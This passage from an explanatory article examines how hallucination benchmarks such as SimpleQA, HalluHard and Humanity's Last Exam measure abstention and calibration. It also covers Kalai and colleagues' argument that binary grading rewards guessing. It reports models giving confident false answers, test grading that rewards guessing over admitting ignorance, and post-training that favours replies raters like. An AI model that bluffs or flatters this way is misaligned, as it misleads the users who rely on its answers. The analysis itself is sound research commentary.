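Epoch AI has gone further and removed most abstentions by changing its prompt. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, since August 2026 it has told models in the prompt that this is "a guessing game, not a test" and that wrong answers carry no penalty. When the prompt contained only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. With the new prompt, the average abstention rate across the retested models fell from 15% to under 1%.

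This change is sensible for Epoch AI's purpose of comparing models' knowledge, since a model that declines 82% of the questions has shown very little of what it knows. But it also turns the set back into an ordinary trivia test, because almost no reply now receives the third grade, for abstention. It also shows how easily an instruction can reduce abstention. If one short paragraph can nearly eliminate it, then much of the difference in how often models abstain without that paragraph comes from how they interpret what the user wants.

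### From short answers to long replies

People usually ask assistants for explanations that contain dozens of facts, and Wei and colleagues left open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to such replies. HalluLens offers some evidence because it tested the same 13 models on both kinds of task. For the long task, the models wrote at least a paragraph about a subject covered on Wikipedia. A judge then split each reply into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia pages.

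| Model | Declined, short | Attempts correct, short | Declined, long | Claims supported, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 73.2% | 8.9% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 51.6% | 22.7% | 45.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.6% | 48.7% | 8.7% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 54.9% | 0.1% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.9% | 21.9% | 0.5% | 52.8% |

Models declined far less often when the task called for a long reply, partly because the long task left out the most obscure half of the pages. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two tasks is about 0.95 for refusal rate but only about 0.6 for accuracy when they did answer. Llama 3.1 405B was the most accurate on short answers, but GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku were both more accurate on long ones. A short-answer set therefore seems better at predicting which models are cautious than which will write accurate paragraphs.

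In a long reply, a model can abstain by leaving out a date it has low confidence in. The judge won't mark the omission "not attempted", because it grades only the claims in the reply. Scoring by the share of supported claims can therefore reward a model for writing very little, so HalluLens also reports a measure that penalises replies with fewer than 32 supported claims.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of long replies, with 950 opening questions on law, medical guidelines, scientific research and programming. Another language model asks follow-up questions, for three turns in all. Outside programming, the model must cite a source for its factual claims. A judge takes up to five claims from each reply, looks for the cited source and reads the full text where it can. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the whole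 reply fails if it uses a package or function that doesn't exist.

Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 60.0% of this material and GPT-5.2 with reasoning on 53.8%. With search, they failed on 30.2% and 38.2%. By contrast, GPT-5 with reasoning and search had reached 95.1% on the short questions in SimpleQA, which is about as high as a set with 3% faulty questions allows. Search makes a single fact easy to find but helps less when a model has to represent a source correctly. On the research questions, only 7.0% of Opus 4.5's claims with search had a bad reference, but 29.5% were not supported by their source.

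A true claim with the wrong citation counts as a failure in these percentages, so a model can do badly on HalluHard while telling the user mostly correct things. The judge also agreed with human annotators less often on content (87.9%) than on references (97.0%), while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of content. Long replies can be much more accurate on other tests. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models had an error rate of around 1% on LongFact, an older test of long replies about well-documented subjects, even without search.

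Multi-turn conversations add a kind of error that a single short question cannot reveal. The failure rate rose in later turns of the legal, medical and research conversations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, because the model's earlier replies are part of its input. In the programming conversations, the failure rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

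To find out when models abstain, the researchers also wrote 350 short questions, some about works of art and papers that don't exist and others about real but obscure ones. Models abstained much more on these questions than in the long conversations, as they had in HalluLens. They also abstained more on the invented items than on the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that models are more likely to guess about a real paper because they have usually seen some trace of it.

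If so, tests built on invented names will overstate how well models recognise what they don't know, because half-known cases are harder. SimpleQA has the advantage of using obscure facts about real people and places. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning than without, especially on the obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less often with reasoning.

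## Hard exams that ask for a stated confidence

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It requires a model to answer every question and state its confidence, whereas SimpleQA lets a model decline to answer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Humanity's Last Exam*. In 2026, *Nature* published a revised account, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, by the two organisations and a consortium of contributors.

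### 2,500 questions that models failed

Nearly 1,000 people, mostly academics and holders of graduate degrees, wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. One biology question asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short answer that a judge can compare with a key.

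Contributors had to try each question on several models first, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed. Human reviewers and the organisers then chose the final 2,500 questions and kept a further set private.

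The prompt, modelled on SimpleQA's stated-confidence test, requires an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. OpenAI's o3-mini checks the answer against the key and extracts the confidence. Accuracy is the main measure, and calibration error is secondary.

The judge is instructed to record a confidence of 100% when a model gives none. A model that replied only "I don't know" would therefore count as wrong and completely confident, which is the worst result the calibration measure allows.

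### Root-mean-square calibration error

The exam doesn't use ECE. Its code comes from *PixMix* (2021), a paper on image classifiers, and computes the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. *AugMix* (2019), another image paper, writes out the formula. In the notation used for ECE, it is

$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

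Squaring the gaps before averaging gives large ones more weight. If half of a model's answers fall in bins with no gap and the other half in bins with a gap of 40 points, the ECE is 20 points and the RMS error is about 28 points. With the same bins, the RMS error is never below the ECE, and the two are equal only if every bin has the same gap.

*AugMix* also bins answers differently, putting 100 in each bin, whereas Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width. With 2,500 questions, that makes 25 bins, each so small that a perfectly calibrated model that got half the questions right would typically show an error of about 5 points by chance.

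*AugMix* also relates the RMS calibration error to the Brier score, which equals the square of that error plus a term for how mixed the right and wrong answers are within each bin. For the overconfident model in the first section, which answered ten questions, the two terms are 0.022 and 0.225, giving a Brier score of 0.247. The second term falls when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The exam reports the RMS error but not this second term, so it measures calibration but not discrimination.

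### How difficulty changes the figure

Suppose a model states 85% confidence on every question. Its calibration error is 80 points on an exam where it gets 5% of the answers right, and 25 points on an exam where it gets 60% right. The error is smaller on the second exam only because the model gets more answers right, since its stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on either exam.

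Something similar happened with o1. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's models the same prompt on Humanity's Last Exam and on GSM8K, a set of simple math problems that the models nearly always solve.

| Model and exam | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0% | 93% | 83 |
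| o1, GSM8K | 96.4% | 100% | 4 |
| o3, Humanity's Last Exam | 20.3% | 55% | 34 |
| o3, GSM8K | 96.7% | 84% | 24 |

o1's accuracy was 88 points lower on the hard set than on GSM8K, the easy one, but its stated confidence was only 7 points lower. It looks very well calibrated on GSM8K only because it is nearly certain of its answers and the test is easy enough that nearly all of them are right.

To test whether o3's much lower calibration error on the hard exam was progress, Han and colleagues kept its answers but replaced its stated confidence with random numbers between 0 and 100. The calibration error was 36, hardly worse than the 34 for o3's own numbers. Accuracy also had no strong visible relation to confidence from bin to bin. The model had spread its confidence over the whole range, which lowers the error on an exam where most answers are wrong, but there was little sign that its confidence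 was higher for the answers it got right.

The prompt also affected the results. When Han and colleagues asked o3 to explain its confidence score, its error on GSM8K fell from 24 to 9, although it never gave the explanation.

### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

Phan and colleagues tested eight models at the exam's launch and found accuracies between 2.7% and 13.4% and calibration errors between 73 and 89. Accuracy was low partly because four of the eight had been used to screen the questions. The other four did about as badly, probably because similar models tend to fail on the same questions. With so few right answers, the calibration error had to be close to the models' usual stated confidence.

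By autumn 2026, the leading model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The table compares this with earlier results, including a February 2026 figure from Scale AI, as cited in Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column gives the calibration error that a model with the same accuracy would have if its stated confidence were always 100%.

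| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (launch) | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 (launch) | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026) | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| First place, autumn 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second place, autumn 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Third place, autumn 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

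Much of the apparent improvement is just higher accuracy. At launch, o1's average stated confidence was 93%. A model that stated 93% on every question and answered 54.8% of them correctly would have a calibration error of about 38, and the leader's is 39. The leader may not behave like o1, but its calibration error gives no reason to think its stated confidence is any better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

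Comparing models with similar accuracy but very different calibration errors is more informative. GPT-5, whose figures match the top entry on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in August 2025, was only slightly more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its calibration error was 22 points lower. The models in second and third place in autumn 2026 have almost the same accuracy, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. Accuracy can't explain these differences, so GPT-5 and the second-placed model must have stated lower confidence, at least on many of the questions they got wrong.

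Even a calibration error of 20 is weak evidence that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. At this level of accuracy, a model that gave random percentages would have an error of about 29, and one that gave 46% every time would have an error of about 5. Testing this ability in the second-placed model would require a measure of discrimination such as AUROC, which the leaderboard doesn't report.

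Small differences in published calibration error deserve no weight. The published RMS error for o1 is 83 points, but by the formula it can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was 85 points.

### Calibration error and hallucination

Phan and colleagues described the high calibration errors as "indicative of confabulation/hallucination". That phrase is not in the corresponding passage of the exam's *Nature* paper, but Scale Labs still presents the launch results as strong evidence of hallucination.

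Kalai and colleagues reject this reading with the two counterexamples from the first section. Both models always report 0% confidence, but the one that is always wrong has no calibration error, while the one that is always right has the largest possible error.

Whether the first counterexample holds depends on what counts as a hallucination. If a hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as fact, a wrong answer marked "0% confidence" arguably isn't one, especially when the prompt required an answer. Kalai and colleagues reply, in effect, that the label may not help because some users ignore low-confidence warnings, so in many applications it would be better to withhold such an answer.

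The second counterexample doesn't depend on the definition, but it has little bearing on the launch results. When a model is right 8% of the time, underconfidence can add very little to its calibration error, so an error of 83 has to come mostly from wrong answers given with high confidence. Phan and colleagues had a point about those results. As accuracy rises, underconfidence can account for more of the error. On GSM8K, o3 made slightly fewer mistakes than o1 but had six times the calibration error, mainly because it stated low confidence in answers that were right.

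A high calibration error on a very hard exam indicates confident mistakes, but the same figure on an easier exam may not. A low calibration error doesn't show that a model makes few mistakes on either exam.

### What a percentage adds to an abstention

A stated confidence still has an advantage over "I don't know", because it lets the user decide whether to rely on the answer. Suppose a well-calibrated model answers 40 questions with 90% confidence and 60 with 60% confidence, and gets 36 right in each group.

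A user who loses one point for each wrong answer should accept both groups and score 32 + 12 = 44. A user who loses three points should accept only the first group and score 24, because accepting the second would lower the score by 36 points. Both users can use the same replies. If the model had instead abstained whenever its confidence was below 75%, the first user would have scored 32 and could not have recovered the other 12 points.

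An abstention also doesn't show how close the model was to answering. "I don't know" may mean that the model had no plausible answer or that it withheld a good guess, and a tester can't tell which without asking again.

These benefits depend on the percentages being informative. If the model had output 72% for all 100 questions, the second user would have had to reject every answer.

### Errors in the answer key

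The exam's selection method tends to collect faulty questions. If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. If 4% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, nearly all of those 2,800 questions would have passed, making up more than a fifth of the 13,000 that went to human review. Human review was a limited safeguard because the organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

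Estimates of how many answers are wrong vary. After a first audit and some corrections, Phan and colleagues had experts check a sample of 200 questions and estimated that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of the public set. According to Wikipedia, the research group FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. In response, Phan and colleagues reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count as disagreement. They argue that lone reviewers miss things, such as a decades-old paper that settles the answer.

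The largest audit is *HLE-Verified* (2026), by Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. They then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
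|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 56 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 45 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 56 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 73 | 63 |

For each model, the calibration error fell by about as many points as accuracy rose, as expected if the models stated much the same confidence while more of their answers counted as right. Across the seven models in the published results, the corrections removed between 7 and 10 points of calibration error and left between 32 and 63. The original answer key therefore made the models look more overconfident than they were, but most of the overconfidence remained after the corrections.

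The size of the correction is uncertain. Human experts made the final decisions, but some of the proposed repairs came from language models that had seen earlier models' answers to the same questions. The new answer key may therefore be biased towards answers that models tend to give, which would make models look more accurate and better calibrated than they are.

Zhai and colleagues also found a sign that stated confidence carries some information. Every model they tested was less confident, on average, when answering questions with faulty wording than when answering the repaired versions, by about 2 to 11 points.

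The Center for AI Safety now maintains a corrected version, HLE-Rolling. According to Scale Labs, the release of September 17, 2026 also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. Correcting the answer key lowers the measured calibration error, while adding harder questions raises it, even if a model's stated confidence stays the same.

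## The argument that grading causes confident hallucination

On Humanity's Last Exam, as on most of the tests described so far, "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in their September 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that this kind of grading helps hallucination persist. *Nature* published a revised version online in April 2026 under a narrower title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang worked at OpenAI, and the fourth author, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech.

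The argument combines a theorem with a claim about incentives. According to the theorem, a base model will make errors about facts that follow no pattern, even if its training text contains no errors. Post-training could teach the model to abstain on such facts, but according to the claim about incentives, developers do too little of this because the tests they care about reward guessing. Evidence for the theorem is not evidence for the claim about incentives, so the two need separate treatment.

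### Tuna sandwiches and birthdays

The theorem grew out of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). One of the paper's examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A predictive phone keyboard is right to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that writes whole sentences by sampling from the same predictions will describe lunches that never happened. Nothing else in the training text shows whether this lunch took place, whereas a model can learn the rules that determine whether a sum is correct.

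In this argument, calibration describes the text a model produces, not its confidence in an answer. A model is calibrated if statements to which it gives about the same probability occur in real text with that probability, on average. Some of those statements can be false, and so never occur in error-free text, as long as others occur more often than the model predicts.

A model could therefore be well calibrated in the usual sense but badly calibrated in this one. If it abstained whenever it didn't know the answer and gave accurate confidence percentages the rest of the time, its ECE could be zero. But it would predict text poorly, because people write "I don't know" much less often than the model would. So the title of the 2023 paper doesn't mean that a model with reliable confidence must hallucinate.

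### "Is this reply valid?"

Kalai and colleagues generalized the result by comparing writing with an easier task, judging what someone else has written. Imagine a pile of texts. Half are valid texts drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. The task is to sort the pile into valid texts and errors. Any language model can do this if it accepts every text to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and rejects the rest. The theorem relates its mistakes at sorting to its mistakes at writing:

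$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly. |V| is the number of valid plausible texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and their total probability in the training source.

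Treating wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected texts separately shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Each plausible error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile. The model accepts an error only if it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so each accepted error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Wrongly rejected texts are valid ones to which the model gives a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model gives the texts it rejects the same total probability as the training source does. The valid texts among them account for very little of that total, so the rest must fall on errors.

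A birthday makes the inequality concrete. Take a person whose birthday appears nowhere in the training text, and leave abstention aside for the moment. There is one valid date, and there are 364 errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It is right about the errors and wrong about the valid date, which makes up half the pile, so err_iiv is 1/2. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The inequality gives

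$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364} - 0 \approx 99.7\%.$$

The model's actual error rate is 364 out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem allows for this through δ. If every reply in the training source is a date, the model has put all its probability on a reply that never appears there, so δ equals 1 and the right-hand side drops below zero.

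Pretraining makes a nonzero δ unlikely. If δ were not zero, multiplying the probability of every text the model accepts by a constant and rescaling the total to one could improve its pretraining score. Training a flexible model to completion should already have made such a simple improvement. As evidence, the preprint reprints OpenAI's diagrams of GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. These are weak support because they show calibration on a multiple-choice exam, not calibration of generated text, as Kalai and Vempala had noted when they used the same diagrams.

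The comparison with sorting also suggests which errors to expect. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can tell good spelling from bad and rarely misspells a word. Counting letters follows a rule too, but a model that reads tokens instead of letters may represent the rule badly. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. Birthdays follow no rule, so even a better network can't work out a birthday it has never seen.

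### The singleton rate

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues make the theorem more useful by replacing err_iiv with a measurable quantity, the singleton rate. This is the share of training examples whose question is answered nowhere else in the training data. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

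Facts seen once can be used to predict errors about facts never seen, through an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then roughly 20%. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday statements appear only once, about a fifth of any further statements from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model writes about such people at the same rate, and it has to make up the dates.

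In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues prove the bound with a neat trick. Training can't depend on the answers to questions that the training text leaves unanswered. One can therefore pretend that a lottery picks those answers after training has finished, and then no method of sorting right answers from wrong ones does better than tossing a coin. With probability of at least 99%,

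$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c.

The correction for sample size is large. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18% for 100 million examples and 8% for one million. For 10,000 examples, there is no guaranteed minimum. The bound approaches 20% for very large collections. It can't rise much higher, because the same theorem describes a calibrated model with an error rate barely above the singleton rate.

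The 2023 paper linked errors to facts that appear only once in the training text, but only for models that write without a prompt and never abstain. The newer version also covers questions and training text with many honest "I don't know" replies. It still assumes that users ask the same mix of questions that appears in the training source, which is unrealistic. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where that assumption fails.

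Other assumptions limit what the bound can explain. *Innovation* (2026), a theory paper about the 2023 result, points out that one version of the bound becomes vacuous once the training collection is large compared with the number of possible unseen statements. Avoiding this requires a further assumption about how regular the probabilities are. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) stresses that counting one-off facts estimates the error rate only if the model is well enough calibrated, which limits the method's use for post-trained assistants.

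The bound also does not explain invented references, a notorious kind of hallucination. Publishers and authors advertise their work, so most titles appear many times in training text, and the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala therefore concluded that invented references were not statistically necessary. The later papers attribute them to networks storing titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but it is a separate explanation that the singleton rate does not support.

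### Testing the bound on films and biographies

The first experimental test, Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026. Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. They trained these on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. By repeating some films more than others, they could set the share of facts that appeared only once from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly linearly, from about 0% to about 50%.

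The direction agrees with the theory, but the size needs explanation. With 100% one-off facts and perfect calibration, the bound would put false statements near 100%. A figure of 50% fits only if miscalibration was also around 50%. Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration rose with the share of one-off facts, but they used the bound to decide what to vary and didn't check it strictly. A bigram model is also crude enough to produce false films for another reason, because the actor no longer affects its output when it generates the director. Models with a longer memory hallucinated less, though the overall relationship was the same.

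Their more surprising experiment reduced hallucination by making calibration worse. They fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies, and in some runs they repeated a few biographies many times, which made the model overconfident about those people. For one model, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas without the repetition it would have kept improving slightly.

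The theory predicts this effect if the repetition moves probability away from half-known facts. But the effect was unreliable. With two GPT-2 models, repetition near the end of training increased hallucination, and repetition at the start reduced it by only 8–10%. The experiments also used only simple, highly structured facts.

The *Nature* paper cites the study as largely confirming the theory. The study's published version lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match Kalai and Vempala. No researchers unconnected to the theory have yet run a comparable test on a large model.

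### Is hallucination inevitable?

The theorem covers base models only. The preprint describes a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know." Such a system is not very useful, but it refutes the idea that every language model must hallucinate.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that hallucination is inevitable. They list every possible model and every possible input, then define a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer on the first input, the second model's answer on the second input, and so on, so that every model is wrong on at least one input. They also use the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. No program can answer this correctly in every case.

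The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a hallucination. In the proof about halting, the model must answer yes or no, so it can't abstain. In the proof that goes down the list, "I don't know" counts as a failure because it differs from the true answer. Mohsin and colleagues correctly remark that a refusal would reveal the model's incompleteness, but an incomplete answer is not a plausible falsehood. Their theorems show that no model can answer everything correctly, which Kalai and colleagues don't dispute.

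### Why a guess never scores lower

If a model can avoid hallucination by abstaining, there must be a reason assistants still guess. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". No response included an admission of not knowing or a question about where the user had seen the letters.

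Their explanation starts with binary grading. Suppose two models know the same things, but one abstains when it is unsure and the other gives its best guess. They score the same on every question the first model answers. When the first model abstains, it gets zero, while the other gets either zero or one. The guesser therefore can't score lower on the whole test, and it scores higher if any of its guesses is right. The *Nature* paper's proof, described earlier, shows that guessing is also the better choice for a model that doesn't yet know the results.

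Giving the model a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still has a better expected score than saying "I don't know" whenever the search fails. The proof assumes that "I don't know" earns no credit, but a few tests list it as the right answer. One question in a test of social bias describes two people of different religions running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct option is that nobody can tell.

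The proof shows that the grading rewards guessing, but not how strongly. Guessing a stranger's birthday raises the average score so little that other differences between two models' scores would hide the gain. The incentive matters most when a model has partial knowledge and its guesses are right perhaps one time in five or ten.

### Ten benchmarks, one exception

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four influential leaderboards, which together cover ten benchmarks. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests and have three tests in common. The other two are for SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam.

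| Benchmark | Task | Grading | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions about a text's form | Automatic checks | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with a key | None |
| WildBench | Real users' requests | Model gives 1–10 points | Partial |
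| BBH | Hard tasks from BIG-bench | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (level 5) | Competition mathematics | Match with a key | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing software | Repair passes tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | Multiple choice or match with a key | None |

WildBench, the exception, probably favors guessing too. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, a description that fits "I don't know" fairly well. A "fair" reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

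The survey supports the claim that prominent tests rarely reward abstention, but it is less clear that all ten benchmarks are relevant to hallucination. A failed software repair is a mistake but not really a false statement presented as fact, and IFEval mostly checks things like whether a text avoids commas. The sample is also small, the researchers chose it themselves, and one of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025.

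Binary grading is so common that abstaining lowers a model's score on nearly every test, so Kalai and colleagues argue that one more hallucination benchmark won't outweigh the rest. They contrast hallucination with the habit of starting every reply with "Certainly", which a developer can fix with one extra test because dropping the word doesn't affect any other score. They conclude that the main benchmarks have to change.

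### o4-mini and GPT-5-mini

SimpleQA grades abstentions separately from wrong answers, a difference that plain accuracy can hide. Kalai and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's smaller models on the whole set. The older one, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. The table gives their scores per 100 questions under three error penalties.

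| Error penalty | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 20.6 − 76.8 = −56.2 | 16.0 − 20.8 = −4.8 |
| 3 | 20.6 − 230.4 = −209.8 | 16.0 − 62.4 = −46.4 |

o4-mini ranks higher on plain accuracy, with 4.6 more correct answers per 100 questions than GPT-5-mini. But it also gave 56 more wrong answers, so any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini ahead. At a penalty of 1, a program that always abstained would beat both models, so even GPT-5-mini, which was much more cautious than o4-mini, was not cautious enough.

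In OpenAI's announcement of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues gave somewhat different figures from an earlier run: 24% correct and 75% wrong for o4-mini, and 22% correct and 26% wrong for GPT-5-mini. The pattern is the same, but the gap in accuracy is only two points. A model's abstention rate evidently depends on the test's settings.

The two models differ in many ways besides their readiness to guess, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guessing. A second run comes closer, in which GPT-5-mini was prompted to make its best guess because only correct answers earned credit. It abstained on 1.5% of the questions, got 21.8% right and got 76.7% wrong. It attempted about 62 more questions per 100 than in its first run and got about 6 more right, so roughly 9% of the extra guesses were right. In the first run, when it wasn't told to guess, 43% of its answers were right.

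GPT-5-mini had therefore abstained mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong. When told to guess, it was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, which scored 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first run came from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge.

### Stating the penalty in the question

An error penalty removes the reward for blind guessing, but someone has to decide how bad each error is. A made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. If a benchmark applies a penalty without stating it (a closed rubric), a model can lose points just because its developer assumed a different penalty. The proposed remedy is an open rubric, which states the penalty in each question.

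The preprint suggests telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct answer earns one and "I don't know" earns zero. This is the break-even formula solved for the penalty. The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3, as in the *Nature* paper.

When the prompt states the scoring rule, one model can be the best at every penalty, because it can guess freely at zero and become more selective as the penalty rises. Under a closed rubric, a model must choose one level of caution, and each level suits some penalties better than others. The preprint calls the ability to adjust "behavioral calibration". A tester can check it by comparing a model's right answers, errors and abstentions at several thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage. Kalai and colleagues want this added to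 benchmarks that developers already use, such as SWE-bench, so that caution no longer lowers a model's headline scores. They also tried open rubrics on four leading models.

### An old idea in a new place

Penalties for errors are much older than language models. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out that a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it when the probability that its best guess is right falls below a threshold set by the penalties for errors and rejections.

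Some exams for people have used the same idea, taking points off for wrong answers or giving some credit for blanks. The preprint lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. On a question with five options, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer means a blind guess gains nothing on average. A student who can rule out one option should still guess, since the chance of being right is then at least 25% and the break-even confidence is 20%.

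Such exams normally tell students the scoring rule in advance. Researchers who penalized language models' errors mostly left the rule out of the prompt, although the preprint cites Wu and colleagues (2025) as an exception. Kalai and colleagues add the idea of stating the rule in the prompts of mainstream tests.

### Would people use a more cautious assistant?

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, doubts that companies would adopt the remedy. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports that Xing argued in an essay for The Conversation that the remedy could greatly increase costs. Users might also leave an assistant that often responds that it can't answer, since many like a confident reply even when it is wrong.

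An open rubric doesn't require caution. It can set the penalty for wrong answers at zero, in which case a good model would guess. A company could choose a low threshold for a trivia game and a high one for medical advice. The commercial worry remains, because someone would still have to choose the default for ordinary conversations, and a cautious one might lose a company customers.

Xing's point suggests another cause of hallucination. heise online's *How OpenAI explains why LLMs appear confident when they have no idea* reports that ChatGPT was cautious at launch, and that users soon wanted more authoritative answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats human feedback as a source of hallucination separate from benchmark scoring, because post-training rewards what human raters like, and raters prefer replies that agree with them. If developers train models to please people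 who dislike hedging, models will keep guessing even after every leaderboard adopts penalties.

### Users don't state a threshold

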